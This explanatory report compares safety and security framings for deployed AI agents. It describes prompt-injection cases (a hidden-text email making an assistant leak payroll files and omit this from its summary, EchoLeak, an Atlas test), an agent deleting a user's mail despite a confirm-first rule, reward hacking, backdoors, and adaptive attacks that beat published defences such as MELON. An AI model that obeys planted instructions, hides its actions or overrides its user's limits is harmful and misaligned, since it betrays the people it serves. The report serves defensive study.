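# Security and Safety as Framings for AI Risk, and Which Comes First for Deployed Agents

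## What AI agents are and two ways they cause harm

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person still has to act on its answer before any harm is done, but an agent can delete a file or send money itself. The harm can be deliberate, when an adversary subverts the system to cause it, or unintended. In the narrow sense, *security* means preventing deliberate harm and *safety* means preventing unintended harm. This report uses the narrow senses unless otherwise noted, although researchers and governments also use both words more broadly and in conflicting ways.

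Organisations that run agents have to divide their effort between preventing the two kinds of harm, and people disagree about which to address first. Both kinds occur through the same few parts of an agent, so the discussion starts with those parts.

### From model to agent

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Ordinary software around the model gives it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model produces either an answer or a request, in a set format, to use one of the tools, such as a request to list every email older than a year. The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so the software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and gives it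 all back to the model, which produces its next request. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the surrounding software the harness, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it scaffolding. Their descriptions of an agent also differ slightly. The Forum requires only that a system use external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user, while Bengio and colleagues add that it does so with little or no human oversight. An assistant that asks before sending each message fits the Forum's description but may not fit the other. Under the second description, whether a product counts as an agent can therefore depend on a setting the user controls.

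At each turn, the model works from its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window contains the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned, all as text regardless of who wrote it. Recall gets worse well before the window is full. Anthropic reports that every model retrieves information less accurately as the amount of text grows, though some degrade more gently than others.

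On a long job, the software therefore uses *compaction*, which means it has the model summarise the history and then starts a fresh window from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, continues from this summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic cautions that a summary that leaves out too much can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. These details can include an instruction the user gave two hours earlier.

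An agent can also have memory, which is separate from its context window. It can save notes to storage and read them back later, which lets it keep track of work across many sessions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a false entry can therefore keep influencing the agent long after the entry's source is gone.

An agent also has permissions, which determine which folders and recipients its tools can reach and whether a person has to confirm an action. Permissions limit the effects of whatever the agent attempts, which is largely determined by the model. A hijack that achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions could, in the Forum's example, leak data or change other systems if the agent has full access to the file system and the stored passwords.

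### An email assistant that fails twice

An assistant that works for the owner of a small design firm might be able to read the inbox, delete messages, open the firm's private files and send email.

On Monday the owner asks the agent to tidy the inbox. The agent sorts the messages by age and sender and deletes the old ones in batches. One of the threads it deletes has an uninformative subject line and no replies for eight months, but it holds the only record of the terms the firm agreed with a client. The request is genuine, the agent has permission to delete the messages, and none of them is deceptive. The owner doesn't mention contracts because any human assistant would know to keep them.

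On Thursday the owner asks for a summary of the unread mail. One message comes from a stranger and looks like an enquiry about prices. Below the enquiry are instructions in white text on a white background for any assistant that processes the message to find the payroll and pricing files, send them to a certain address and leave this out of the summary. The agent sends the files and gives the owner a summary that doesn't mention it.

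The agent had the same model, tools and permissions on Monday and Thursday, but only the leak involved an adversary. Without the stranger, the agent would not have leaked the payroll file, though it would still have deleted the contract thread.

Failures much like both of these have occurred in real products. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her main inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She had first tested the agent on a small "toy" mailbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that hundreds of emails were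 lost and classifies the case as a malfunction in which the agent ignored a safety rule.

The agent may have lost the instruction to ask first rather than ignored it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* traces the trouble to compaction, in which the software compressed the history after the big inbox filled the context window. The instruction probably did not survive. This explanation is still partly guesswork. Yue had also removed instructions to be proactive from the agent's configuration files beforehand, and said she had not worked out whether she had missed one.

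The leak's counterpart is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found that one email with hidden instructions could make Copilot search internal files and pull out sensitive data, without the user clicking on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw and said no customers were affected. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, blamed a basic flaw in the design of agents, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

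OpenAI has produced a similar attack against its own browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attack came from another model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses.

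In the accident, a real person lost email, while the two attacks were demonstrations. This does not show that accidents are the greater risk, because researchers look for holes like EchoLeak so that vendors can close them before criminals use them. Victims are also more likely to notice an accident like this one. Someone whose inbox empties on the screen knows at once, whereas in Aim's attack, Copilot hid where its instructions had come from.

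### Terms for what went wrong

An *adversary* is someone who deliberately looks for and uses a system's weaknesses, as Thursday's stranger did. A *threat model* is a statement of who or what might cause harm, what they can do and what needs protection. For the leak, it might be that anyone can send the firm an email, nobody outside can log in, and the private files must stay private. A threat model doesn't have to include an adversary. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial threat models. Monday's would be non-adversarial: the agent can delete anything in the mailbox, it may misjudge what matters, and the correspondence needs protection.

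The stranger's email is *untrusted content*, meaning text or other input that reaches an agent from a source with no authority to instruct it. The stranger used the email for *prompt injection*, which is planting instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user.

A *jailbreak* is input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum counts malicious user input as a "direct" form of prompt injection, so the two terms overlap in some of the literature. *Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of a working AI system to harm others, as when the firm's owner has the assistant send clients false invoices. Misuse often involves a jailbreak but doesn't require one, since a false invoice looks much like a true one and a model may have no reason to refuse. Not every jailbreak leads to misuse, either.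 Qi and colleagues note that casual users sometimes attack these systems out of curiosity or for amusement.

Bengio and colleagues define *alignment* as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that people intend or value, or that their norms require. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users want. Whether Monday's deletion was misalignment depends on facts the owner cannot see. If the model was able to recognise the thread as important but cleared it anyway because its training had favoured clearing, the term fits. If it simply failed to recognise a contract, the problem was competence. Bengio and colleagues use the broader word *malfunction* for any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which covers both cases.

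One way training can favour the wrong thing is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Designers cannot measure "a well-kept inbox" directly, so they reward something they can count, such as how few messages remain, and a model that deletes everything gets the highest score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable once something optimises hard against it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for a room free of mess and switches off its own vision so that it sees none.

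### How aviation and nuclear power divided the problem

Engineers separated accidents from attacks long before AI agents existed. In aviation, as Qi and colleagues describe it, safety governance includes standards for aircraft facilities and procedures for operating the aircraft, while security governance covers passenger and cargo screening, reinforced cockpit doors and armed officers on board. A checklist helps a tired crew avoid mistakes, but it does not stop a hijacker. Safety and security require different expertise, resources and people, which partly explains why they grew into separate systems.

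Nuclear power made the same distinction between safety, such as a cooling system that keeps a reactor from overheating, and security, such as guards who keep thieves away from the fuel. In this field, secrecy increased the separation. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered sharing its techniques with other countries, safety techniques were often easier to share, because details of its security could expose weaknesses at home. Negotiators then had to specify which they meant, especially because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both. Treaties, laws and arrangements for sharing information developed separately for safety and security, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

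Specialising in this way can lead each side to assume that the other is handling a problem. American medical device makers already worked under a risk-management framework for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Congress followed with legislation in 2022.

AI research has inherited some of the same boundaries. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's official vocabulary of attacks on AI, leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Either exclusion is a reasonable way to limit a document's scope. But a developer who used only the attack vocabulary would find a good deal about attacks like Thursday's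 email and nothing about failures without an adversary, like Monday's tidy-up.

Qi and colleagues thought in 2024 that security was being neglected, at least in the reports that companies published with their language models. In one of Meta's reports, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of those five referred to attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, and these predate the spread of agents. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief instead concentrates on attacks, and mentions that the same measures may also help prevent accidental harm.

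### The question of priority

A *deployed agent* is one that customers or staff are using, rather than one in training or internal testing. The firm's owner has a deployed agent and cannot retrain the model inside it, but can narrow its permissions, require confirmation for some actions, keep backups and watch what it does. Each of these measures takes time or makes the agent less useful, so their order matters.

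Some measures would help in both cases. If the agent had to ask before deleting or sending anything, the owner might have stopped it from deleting the contract thread and sending the payroll file, provided the owner read the requests before approving them. Other measures would help in only one case, such as refusing mail from unknown senders, which would have prevented the leak but not the deletion. A backup would have restored the contract thread, but it could not have retrieved the payroll file from the stranger who received it. The argument over priority is mostly about these narrower measures, and about whether those against attackers should come before those against mistakes when an agent is already reading its owner's mail.

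## Competing definitions of AI safety and AI security

In their narrow senses, *safety* concerns unintended harm and *security* concerns intended harm. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls a division along these lines "conventional (but not universal)". Some writers instead distinguish the terms by whether the AI system or the world around it needs protecting, and others use one word for nearly everything. The choice of definition affects which should come first, because putting "security first" means doing different work under each one.

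Even before modern AI, engineers working on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, came from disciplines that used "safety" and "security" differently. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) argued that avoiding misunderstandings early in a design saves time and helps engineers cover the risks more completely. The meanings are also unsettled in AI, where the networking company Cisco (2025) describes the terms as still "inconsistently defined" among researchers, policymakers and practitioners.

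### Dividing harm by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They call an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They call it secure if it stays resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and so preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability. In computer security, confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information, integrity means nobody has tampered with the information or the system, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

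On this account, a security problem needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. In the design firm's payroll leak, the asset was the payroll file, the adversary was the stranger, and the vulnerability was that the assistant would follow instructions in an email. Without the stranger, the assistant would still have had this flaw, but nobody would have been exploiting it.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Suppose the message is an amount to pay, 417, and noise on the line occasionally changes a digit. Alice can add a *checksum*, a short value that anyone can calculate from the message by a public rule. A toy rule is to add up the digits, which gives 12. If noise turns the message into 497, Bob's digits add up to 20 instead of the 12 that Alice sent, so he knows something went wrong. This rule would miss two swapped digits. The original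 example uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a more thorough rule of the same kind.

Now suppose Eve intercepts the message and wants Bob to pay 917. She changes the amount, works out the new checksum, 17, and sends both, so Bob's check passes. A more elaborate checksum would not help, because Eve can apply a public rule as easily as Alice can.

Alice therefore needs a *message authentication code*, or MAC. She and Bob agree on a secret key *k* beforehand, and she calculates a tag, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), from the message *m* and the key. A checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), depends only on the message. Bob repeats the MAC calculation with his copy of the key. Eve can still change the amount, but she can't produce a matching tag without the key, so Bob rejects the forgery. A checksum is enough against noise because random errors aren't chosen to keep the checksum valid.

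The keyed code would also catch the noise, since a randomly changed message is very unlikely to match its tag. But it would not catch Alice's own mistakes, so good security does not make separate safety work unnecessary. If Alice types 4,170 by mistake, her tag is still valid and Bob pays ten times too much. The key shows that the message came from Alice unaltered, not that the amount was right. The deletion of the contract thread resembles Alice's typing error, because nobody tampered with anything and a check for tampering would have found nothing.

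*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts these definitions. Its examples of typical safety failures are objectives that don't match what people intended, skills that break down in new conditions, and behaviour too long and complicated for human overseers to judge.

A definition based on intent still leaves open whose intent matters. Rescorla lists several parties who could make an AI system misbehave, including the model provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, and the outside systems it contacts. The email assistant might be well defended against strangers but have no defence against a dishonest model provider, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying against whom.

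### Dividing harm by what needs protection

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what is being protected. In their account, safety typically means preventing harm that a system might inflict on its external environment, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Security typically means protecting the system itself from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders, for example by keeping planted errors out of the data it learns from. In the forum post *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works in AI governance similarly defines safety as protecting humans from AI and security as protecting AI from malicious humans.

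Qi and colleagues treat threat models as a separate part of their framework. They say that security work mostly assumes an adversary, while safety work has concentrated on accidents. They add that adversaries are becoming more important to safety because a compromised system can hurt people. They use the word "typically" because they are describing the habits of two research communities, whereas Lin and colleagues propose a boundary between safety and security.

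Qi and colleagues divide an attack that hurts people into stages. The adversary compromises part of the system, the system behaves abnormally, and that behaviour damages something outside it. The initial compromise is a security failure, and the resulting damage is a matter of safety. The payroll leak would count as both, since the hijacking of the assistant falls under security and the harm to the staff whose pay the stranger can now read falls under safety.

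This approach requires a boundary around the system, which is hard to draw for an agent. Qi and colleagues place users and the valuable assets associated with a system in its environment, which would put the firm's inbox outside the system. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, counts an agent's memory and data sources among its components, which would put the inbox inside. Deleting an email would therefore be damage to the world under Qi and colleagues' definition, but damage to the system under the NVIDIA and Lakera framework.

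### Where the two definitions agree

Classifying harms separately by cause and by target gives four kinds. The table counts the inbox and the firm's files as part of the world outside the assistant.

| | Harm to the AI system | Harm to the world outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody intended the harm** | The assistant gets caught in an endless loop, uses up its computing allowance and stops working. | The owner asks for an efficient schedule, and the assistant cancels a doctor's appointment. |
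| **An adversary intended the harm** | An intruder copies the model, or plants false examples in its training data. | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out the payroll file. |

The copied model is a security problem under both definitions, because the intruder acted on purpose and because the loss falls on the AI system. The cancelled appointment comes from Ghosh and colleagues' example of an ambiguous request, in which the agent sacrifices medical and family events to improve a measure of productivity. It is a safety problem under both definitions, because there is no attacker and the harm falls on the user.

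The two definitions classify the payroll leak differently. It is only a security failure under the definition based on intent, but it is both a security failure and a safety failure under the definition based on what needs protection, with one label for each end of the chain of events.

The endless loop is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues count software bugs as safety problems, but their formal definition of safety concerns harm to individuals, environments or institutions, so the loop qualifies only because the firm loses money or service. Under Qi and colleagues' definitions, the damage to the system suggests a security problem, but their description of security also mentions malicious actors, and the loop involves none. Read strictly, their definitions put it in neither category. Ghosh and colleagues list endless loops as an availability problem, and therefore a security problem,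 even though they too define security as protection against adversaries. A team that uses these definitions to divide its duties would need to specify who is responsible for an agent that has stopped working.

### What each narrow sense leaves out

A system can be safe or secure without being both. Lin and colleagues give as examples a car that drives well in normal conditions but that a hacker could take over remotely, and a medical system that keeps its records private but has built-in biases.

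Security in the narrow sense does not address bias and other problems that can arise without an attacker. Ghosh and colleagues give two examples of such safety failures. An agent that sorts job applications can reject people from a protected group, and a research agent can fill a medical report with invented numbers. Overreliance is another problem. Qi and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The model made the error, but it caused harm because the lawyers trusted the answer without checking it. Models can also fail when the world differs from their training data, or express more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

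Safety in the narrow sense does not fully cover model theft or data poisoning. A thief can copy a model's files, or question the model often enough to build an imitation from its answers. The stolen copy may be accurate and fair, and work as well for the thief as for the owner. In *data poisoning*, an attacker alters a small part of the training data so that the finished model makes errors on chosen inputs or contains a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour the attacker can trigger later. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

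Training data can also leak from a finished model. Neural networks memorise some of what they learn from, and Qi and colleagues report that attackers have recovered large chunks of training text word for word, even from chatbots in public use. A subtler attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the data, but that can still be damaging if the data came from, for example, the patients of one clinic. Attackers also target the developer's standing instructions to a model, because some companies treat them as trade secrets.

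### When one word covers both

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* uses safety in a much wider sense. The first edition, in 2025, counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. The 2026 edition keeps this breadth, and its glossary defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". That definition covers both examples in the table of harm to the outside world. The glossary defines security separately and more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

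The definition is a poor guide to what the 2026 edition covers. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They also include systemic risks, such as job losses, which need not come from misuse or malfunction. Anyone comparing "AI safety" findings across publications would have to check each publication's scope as well as its glossary.

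Lin and colleagues trace the wide sense of "AI safety" to the mid-2000s, when people worried about hypothetical machines more capable than humans began using the term for the whole task of keeping such machines beneficial. Accidents in ordinary machine learning became a prominent topic later, notably with the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treated security as a separate but closely related field. The term is still used both in the wide sense and for the narrower concern with accidents.

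Ghosh and colleagues also treat safety as the broader term. They define it as preventing unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as the part that deals with adversaries. They include security in safety because a weakness in one component, such as a tool that accepts data from anywhere, can harm a user several steps later, and the usual severity scores for software vulnerabilities don't measure that harm. But they then say they will use the two words interchangeably for the rest of the paper, and the words are hard to keep apart once every security failure counts as a potential safety failure.

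The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agent security extends "security" to cover accidental harm to users from misaligned actions, as well as attacks on agents. It leaves out criminals who use agents to attack somebody else. The brief also describes agents inside an organisation as possible *insider threats*, a term it defines to include people who damage data or systems unintentionally. A clerk who wipes a database by mistake is already a security matter under that definition, so an agent that does the same can easily be treated as one.

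The US government has used a similar but narrower definition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, covers attacks, deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. The deleted contract thread would plausibly qualify, since the owner can no longer access the firm's own record. The biased sorting of job applications probably would not, because every file remains intact, private and accessible. NIST therefore includes accidents only when they cause the kinds of damage attackers traditionally cause.

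These wide definitions make it difficult to argue about priority. "Security first" in the Forum's sense would include preventing the accidental deletion, and "safety first" in the sense used by Bengio and colleagues would include stopping the stranger, so two people could adopt opposite slogans and then do the same work. To disagree about whether an engineer should spend the next month on attackers or on mistakes, they need the narrow senses or other words for the same distinction.

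### How one kind of failure causes the other

The narrow senses of safety and security separate incidents by cause, but real incidents can involve both. In the simplest case of a security breach leading to a safety failure, an attacker takes control of an autonomous vehicle, which then crashes. For agents, Ghosh and colleagues match several breaches with the harm that follows. For example, a prompt injection leads to a dangerous action with a tool, and a false entry in the agent's memory leads to bad decisions later.

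Attackers can also target safeguards. An emergency shut-off protects people from a malfunctioning machine only if nobody has disabled it, and a filter that blocks harmful text in ordinary use may fail against someone who studies how to get past it. Lin and colleagues compare this to a building whose earthquake-resistant design does little good if intruders can switch off its structural monitors. But Qi and colleagues say that a compromised component can, but need not, lead to damage outside the system. For example, a competitor who steals a chatbot's system prompt may harm only the prompt's owner.

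In the other direction, a safety flaw can give an attacker an opening. A model that training has made too compliant will follow an instruction in a web page as readily as one from its user, which makes prompt injection easier. If a model's biases are predictable, someone spreading disinformation can exploit them. A carelessly configured tool can expose customers' details without any attack, and a criminal who finds them can commit identity theft.

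An agent can break a security rule without an attacker. Ghosh and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that contacts suppliers, negotiates aggressively and impersonates a human without permission. They call this an authorisation failure, which is a security term, but the cause is the agent's own misaligned pursuit of a good deal.

Fixing a safety or security problem can also create a problem of the other kind. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a flaw, the developer patches it, and the patch introduces a new weakness. Making a model easier to inspect helps engineers find mistakes but may also show attackers where it is vulnerable. Training a model against attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary requests. Lin and colleagues argue from plausible cases and earlier research and don't measure how often these problems occur, so their account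 is better evidence that safety and security work can interfere with each other than that they usually do.

### What each definition is good for

Separating safety from security by intent is most useful for choosing methods. Alice uses a checksum if she expects noise and a secret key if she expects Eve. Likewise, an engineer can estimate a system's typical failures or plan for the worst an opponent could do. Lin and colleagues add that the distinction helps funders decide which risks their money is meant to reduce. The distinction also makes tests fairer. Qi and colleagues point out that critics sometimes dismiss training models to refuse harmful requests because determined attackers get round it. This training still reduces accidental harm, which a single verdict on whether it "works" would hide.

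Intent is less useful during an incident. An owner who sees an agent emptying their inbox cannot tell whether an intruder or a misunderstanding is responsible, and has to stop the agent either way. Intent also does not sort the rules people write for agents into safety and security. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of such rules, observes that whether a constraint counts as safety or security depends on the source of risk someone has in mind, not on its wording. "Ask before sending a file outside the firm" is a security rule for someone worried about planted emails and a safety rule for someone worried that the assistant will attach the wrong document, though the software enforces it the same way for both.

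Dividing by what needs protection helps with taking stock and assigning responsibility. The owner of the design firm can protect the client files, but can do little to stop a thief copying the model from its developer's servers. The division also gives researchers a reason to study a safeguard as worth defending in itself, even while jailbreaks produce answers too crude to be dangerous. *For Policy's Sake*, a post by a lawyer, reports that this division helps policy teams assign accountability. It applies the division to the EU's AI Act, matching the articles on transparency and human oversight to safety and those on cybersecurity to security. It also anticipates the objection that such categories can become separate departments that don't talk to each other. The post lists agents that copy their own code to the outside under security, which fits badly with its definition of security as protection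 from malicious humans.

An umbrella term suits a body responsible for all harm. An employee whose salary becomes public suffers the same loss whether an attacker hijacked the assistant or the assistant attached the wrong file by mistake, so a regulator counting such losses has good reason to group them. But listeners may understand the term differently. Qi and colleagues describe academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume these include defence against attackers, while the policymakers they persuade use the narrower sense and leave security out. Cisco avoids this confusion by keeping both words, as complementary parts of a single risk framework.

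None of these definitions specifies how much harm is acceptable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) addresses that question using an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, based on society's current values. Computer security, by contrast, often means enforcing a policy in which a system's owner decides which states it may enter, and any other state is a breach. A gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open is secure in this sense, but the safety of people near the owner depends on laws, training and the owner's conduct.

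Singhal concludes that the leading AI developers' "safety frameworks" are closer to security, because the developers write the limits and then check whether the model stays within them. If classified by intent, much of this work would still count as safety, since a model can exceed its limits with no adversary present. Singhal presents the contrast as an aid to analysis, not as a strict division between disciplines. The contrast does show that permissions alone are not enough, since the firm's assistant stayed within its permissions and broke no policy when it deleted the contract thread.

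## Why accident rates do not predict attack rates

A company that has run an agent for a year without trouble knows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but much less about how well it would withstand an attack. Accidents arise from the tasks people happen to give the agent, whereas an attacker chooses the input. Engineers therefore estimate and reduce losses from accidents and attacks in different ways.

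### Average loss and worst loss

Safety work, as Qi and colleagues describe it, usually tries to minimise the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to meet:

> Choose *d* to minimise Σ *P*(*x*) × *L*(*d*, *x*), added up over all inputs *x*.

Here *d* is the design of the system, including its model, permissions and checks. An input *x* is everything the agent reads during a task, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that ordinary use produces that input. *L*(*d*, *x*) is the loss, in money or some other unit, when design *d* receives input *x*. Σ means "add up", and the total is the *expected loss*. Each failure adds its probability times its loss, so a very rare failure adds little unless the loss is very large.

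Security work tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can force:

> Choose *d* to minimise max *L*(*d*, *a*), taken over all inputs *a* in the set *A*.

*A* is the set of inputs the adversary can produce under the threat model. For the design firm's email assistant, it might contain every possible email from a stranger but nothing that only the owner can type. *L* is the same loss as before, and "max" takes its largest value over *A*. This is a *minimax* problem, because the defender minimises what the attacker maximises. *P* does not appear in this formula, so an input that ordinary use would almost never produce counts as much as a common one.

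Qi and colleagues argue that accidental failures stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so past data gives reasonable estimates, apart from rare surprises. Attackers, they argue, keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point, so their past behaviour is a poorer guide to future attacks.

### A failure that occurs once in a million tasks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ordinary task in a million contains a phrase that makes an agent send a file to the wrong person. If the agent does 100,000 tasks a day across all its customers, it makes this mistake 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 times a day, or about once every ten days.

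Suppose an attacker learns the phrase and can place it in 1% of the tasks, perhaps by posting it on a web page the agent often reads. If the phrase works every time, the agent fails 100,000 × 1/100 = 1,000 times a day. That is 10,000 times the accident rate, although the agent is the same. The number of successful attacks depends on how many tasks the attacker can reach, not on the one-in-a-million figure.

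Repairs can also affect the two rates very differently. Suppose the failure has 1,000 equally common triggers, which together cause the one failure per million tasks, and engineers remove 990 of them. Accidents fall by 99%, to about one every thousand days. An attacker who knows one of the ten remaining triggers can still cause 1,000 failures a day.

### What ordinary testing can measure

A test of 10,000 ordinary tasks would have about a 1% chance of including one of the original triggers, so the agent would very probably pass. In a month of use, it would do three million tasks and have about a 95% chance of failing at least once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They give the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries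 as

> 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ is the probability that the first query produces the failure, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on. Each bracket is the chance that one query goes well. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that all of them do.

Even a query the model answers properly can have a small probability of producing a bad answer on another try. Jones and colleagues estimate these probabilities for a small set of queries and use the largest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. With 900 queries they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the people trying to misuse the model in these experiments did not adapt to its answers.

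Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from each conversation, having a new model write a replacement, and using the rate of bad replies as a forecast for the new model. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that the previous model's rates would continue. Simulation did no better than that assumption overall, though it was more accurate for eight of the eleven behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The overall result supports Qi and colleagues' view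 that known accident risks are fairly stable.

OpenAI cautions that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which would include the invented trigger. It also recommends continued adversarial testing, because replayed ordinary conversations contain few of the inputs an attacker would look for.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many tests of security defences have had a similar limitation. Researchers counted how many attacks from a fixed list still worked after they added a defence. These tests left out *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it succeeds.

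Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences this way, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The defences added instructions to the model's prompt, trained the model on examples of attacks, used a separate model as a filter, or relied on a hidden test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

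The study used four kinds of attack, each of which repeatedly proposes texts, scores the results and revises the best candidates. The first uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the text would affect its output. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people took part and between them beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them.

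One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted content so that the model keeps following it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this kind of defence, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One text the search found presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

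MELON is a defence that runs the agent twice, first normally and then in a hidden test that replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the tool content rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The attack search got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked. With the MELON paper and code, the search reached 95% by adding a note instructing any system summarising the text to ignore the malicious instructions. The agent then followed those instructions only in the first run, so MELON found no match.

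One working attack can discredit a defence because, in the minimax formula, the worst input determines the result, however many other inputs the system handles well. An attacker can also reuse a text that works or sell it. A thousand failed attacks may only mean that the testers did not think of the right one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust.

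The researchers gave the attackers large computing budgets and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break, so their figures do not mean that 90% of real attacks would succeed. The competition results suggest that some defences made attacks harder. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of contestants' submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. If each try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about nine tries on average without MELON and 250 with it. But on GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, submissions succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it.

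Studies in 2026 also found a gap between fixed and adaptive tests, though often a smaller one. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences, including PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. Adaptive attacks got past it 28% of the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, though the adaptive test used 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

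Some defences outside the model did better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but got no secrets past ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a policy, also held up in *AutoDojo*. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that most evidence for such outside defences still comes from fixed tests, on which model-based defences also looked strong until adaptive attackers broke them.

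### Training and testing with a stronger attacker

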